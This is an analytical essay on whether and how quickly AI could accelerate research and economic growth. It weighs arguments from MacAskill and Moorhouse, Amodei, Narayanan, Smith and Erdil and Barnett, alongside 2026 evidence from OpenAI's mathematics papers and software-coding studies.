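Suppose each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but halves how much a further 1 per cent gain improves AI's ability to run a chemistry laboratory. After a thousandfold gain, algorithms would improve eight times as fast, but laboratory ability would still improve at its original pace. If the effect shrank by more than half each time, laboratory ability would improve more and more slowly even as algorithmic progress sped up.

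Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause this. Larger training runs might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work where good data are scarce. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

For this reason, they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, programming and perhaps computational chemistry. It could also become broad if, for example, a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. AI could then learn laboratory work on the job, and the shortage of data would matter much less.

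### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They assume that human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and that productivity, their measure of technology, grows by 1.25 per cent a year, or about 3.5-fold over a century.

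MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with how fast AI research effort could grow. When they wrote in 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, or by 2,400 per cent. They call this 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, which is 4 per cent a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because AI effort would double about 4.6 times a year and human effort once in about 18 years, which makes AI's doublings about 80 times as frequent.

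That difference is still very large, so once AI contributes as much to research as people do, it soon accounts for nearly all research effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's equation to convert effort into progress. For the whole economy they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which gives a return to research of only about 0.3. Their calculation of what a century in a decade requires has two steps:

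- To make technology improve ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10.
- To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, or about 29-fold over ten years.

The total increase is about 620-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, training compute stops growing when AI matches human researchers, and there is no software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress according to the equation. The argument therefore requires AI that can replace human researchers and then keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

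It also requires thinking to be a good substitute for laboratories, equipment and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical inputs by giving thinking a weight of 70 per cent, roughly labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, AI research effort has to rise about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold.

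But this adjustment sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. The table shows the effect of lower values if the weights stay the same, physical inputs are fixed and AI supplies unlimited thinking from the first day.

| σ | Highest possible research effort, compared with the start | Most progress possible in ten years |
|---|---|---|
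| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | About 410 times | About 110 years |
| 0.71 | About 20 times | About 45 years |

A century of progress in a decade is just possible if σ is 0.83 and far from possible if it is 0.71, unless laboratories and equipment also multiply. The paper doesn't estimate σ for research, so its conclusion is less certain than the huge margin in its conservative scenario suggests. Even so, 45 years of progress in ten would be a dramatic change.

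MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider an alternative equation, based on a point from Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers find less and less work to do in parallel. With this equation, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They accept that if ideas do get harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

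They expect AI to reduce the need for physical experiments. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. Progress in mathematics and computing could also raise the average pace of technological progress, even if particle physics or medicine did not advance.

The argument about averages is less persuasive, because a field that improves quickly can shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of American output, and making food even cheaper would add little to growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this problem. If software became almost free, the pace of economic progress would depend more on housing, health care and other things that software can't replace.

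### What limits very able AI in biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei reaches a similar conclusion by examining one field, biology, in detail. Amodei, a former biologist, is Anthropic's chief executive and so has a commercial interest in optimism about AI. He imagines AI that does everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. He then asks how much the added intelligence would help, and how soon. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more thought, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

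Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years or decades. Good data are also scarce. For example, a measurement of thousands of proteins may not show which type of cell each one came from. The body's chemistry is so interconnected that biologists find it hard to change one part without affecting others. Clinical trials add regulation and paperwork.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold. He estimates that researchers make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since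 the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example may make insight look more important than it is, because it was chosen from the curiosities that turned out to be valuable. In the 1980s, biologists knew of many other oddities in bacteria, most of which were presumably less useful. An AI system would have had to work out which were worth pursuing, partly through experiments. But many AI systems could investigate different oddities at once, and Amodei thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another.

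In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to a thousand years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error that AI can't run in parallel.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, which seem the most obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and researchers need a very large trial to detect such a small benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months.

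Better drugs help less with safety testing. However well a drug works, researchers need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Treatments for ageing are hard to test quickly because their full effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will predict what happens in people and so reduce the need for repeated trials.

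Small administrative delays would also matter more as everything else got faster, because a month is a third of a three-month project but less than 1% of a ten-year one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advisers to the US drug regulator met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

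### How quickly each field can check a result

The time it takes to find out whether an idea works limits both how fast research can proceed and how much practice an AI system can get. A model can practise on millions of programming problems, but if a drug trial takes five years, the model gets only two rounds of results in a decade. The table gives rough times for four fields.

| Field | Early check | Full check |
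|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks a formal proof in minutes or hours | Experts assess a major result over months or years |
| Software | Automated tests take seconds to hours | Customers use the product for weeks or months |
| Hardware | Engineers simulate a design in hours or days | Engineers build prototypes and factories over months or years |
| Drug development | Cell experiments take days or weeks | Human trials usually take years |

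Faster thinking therefore helps some fields far more than others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours on formalisation and verification. If the thinking had been ten times as fast and the other steps no faster, the total would have fallen from 105 hours to about 26, a fourfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, a drug that takes two years to design and eight years to test would reach patients only 1.2 times as fast if design were ten times as fast.

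In hardware, AI could improve designs much faster than companies can manufacture them. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, although Tesla completed its Shanghai factory in ten months. They imagine fully automated factories that can each build another in two years. If three-quarters of the factories did this every two years, their number would double about every two and a half years. That would be very fast growth for an industry, but much slower than that of software whose efficiency doubles every few months.

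Results in a field can also become easier to check. Biologists used to determine the structure of each protein by experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its work by experiment would have taken about 80 years. However, the predictions don't fully explain how a protein behaves, and researchers still have to test any drug based on them in people. AI made one step of drug research much faster, so the remaining steps now take up a larger share of the total time.

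### OpenAI's mathematical papers

If AI progress spreads first to fields where results can be checked quickly, mathematics should be among the earliest to benefit. Evidence from 2026 supports this. Only a year earlier, OpenAI staff had embarrassed the company by claiming that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of problems had missed.

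In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten proofs came with complete versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of them.

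Many of these results still lack full verification. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

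A computer can check that the conclusion of a complete Lean proof follows from a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. OpenAI says the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful chatbot service. If an expert needed two weeks to review each of the 372 groups, reviewing the whole release would take one person about 14 years.

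Poor writing makes the review slower. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A correct proof that nobody can follow settles a question but gives other researchers few ideas to build on. However, OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it published in May, has already led to further research.

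The papers are strong evidence that AI's recent gains extend beyond programming and AI research, but much weaker evidence that technology will advance faster. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that mathematical AI could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but the effect may take a long time to appear. For example, engineers already use computers to approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, so answering the mathematicians' question about these equations won't by itself lead to better aircraft.

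### More code, but not as much finished software

Software is closer to everyday use than pure mathematics, and programmers adopted AI early. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. If both figures describe the same developers, each release now involves more than twice as much coding as before.

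Some of the extra code may improve products without adding releases, since a release with ten new features counts the same as one with two. Companies may also need time to turn the extra code into products. But the gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases fits what happened at Anthropic, where engineers added eight times as much code while the company's progress roughly doubled. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else.

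The result matters for other fields because software has unusually few physical obstacles. A company can test a program in minutes and send it to millions of customers the same day. If nearly tripling coding activity brings only 30 per cent more releases, a similar increase in new drug designs could have very little effect on the number of approved drugs. However, the study covers AI that assists programmers. An AI system that could also review, test and release software would remove some of the delays that now hold back the extra code.

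### Slow adoption and sudden adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations take decades to benefit fully from a powerful technology, but they compare AI's likely effects with those of the industrial revolution. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote by Narayanan published by AI as Normal Technology, describes four stages: developers improve AI models, companies build products with them, early adopters experiment, and organisations change how they work.

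Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and left the rest of the factory as it was, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they rearranged factories around the assembly line, with power wherever they needed it. That took about 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks the equivalent change has not really started even in software engineering, which would help explain why so much additional code has led to so few additional releases.

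This is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities, but it applies less strongly to discovery. For technology to advance faster, research laboratories have to reorganise, and there are far fewer of them than firms in the whole economy. AI systems, unlike electric motors, could also do some of the reorganising. Narayanan himself says that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

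Slow adoption could still hold back the later stages of research, which depend on hospitals recruiting patients for trials and manufacturers ordering new machines. It would also reduce the revenue that AI companies use to buy chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to overcome much of the resistance to adoption, because a country that let automated factories expand freely could soon have most of the world's industry. That seems plausible for factories but less so for drug trials, where a government that relaxed its rules would put its own citizens at risk.

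Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion in November 2026, argues that adoption is often sudden. In his view, a technology does little for a given use until it is good enough to be worth buying, and then productivity in that use rises very quickly for a fairly short time. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines that found this pattern.

Steady improvement in an AI system's reliability can make it suddenly useful. Suppose a laboratory procedure has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the procedure correctly only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent reliability per step it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A laboratory might have no use for the first system but let the last one carry out the whole procedure.

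Smith and Narayanan both use the example of electricity, and they can both be right. A factory could gain quickly once it reorganised, but decades passed before most had done so. The effect on the whole economy depends on how close together the productivity gains come. If AI doubles productivity in every industry, one after another over 40 years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to average annual growth over that period. If every industry makes the change within ten years, it adds about 7 points.

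Faster AI research could bring jumps in technological progress closer together, because a general-purpose system that improves quickly would become good enough for many uses at about the same time. But uses that need robots, new buildings or regulatory approval would probably still come later.

Many AI researchers also expect a delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. They answered before AI agents did much research, but similar surveys since 2016 had produced almost the same figures.

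### Automating research and automating everything else

Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that forecasters pay too much attention to automated research. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They attribute only a modest part of economic growth to deliberate research, and much of the rest to investment in equipment and to experience on the job.

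The United States spends roughly 3.5 per cent of its output on research and development. If 70 per cent of that pays for labour, research workers receive about 2.5 per cent of output, while all workers together receive about 60 per cent. Automating every job would therefore replace about 24 times as much paid work as automating research alone.

Wages are a poor measure of the value of research, however, because a discovery benefits many people who never pay for it. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, ten years of automated research would raise productivity about 3.5-fold, compared with about 13 per cent at the usual pace. That gain would far exceed the researchers' wages. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of where AI will soon earn money than as a reason to expect slow technological progress.

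They also argue that AI able to do all the work of research could do most other jobs too, since research involves handling equipment and working with people as well as abstract thought. If so, research wouldn't speed up greatly while the rest of the economy stayed the same. The evidence from 2026 counts against this argument for mathematics and much of AI research, where AI has advanced quickly without any physical skill. The argument fits experimental science better. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Until robots improve, chemistry laboratories will need human hands for much the same reasons that restaurant kitchens do.
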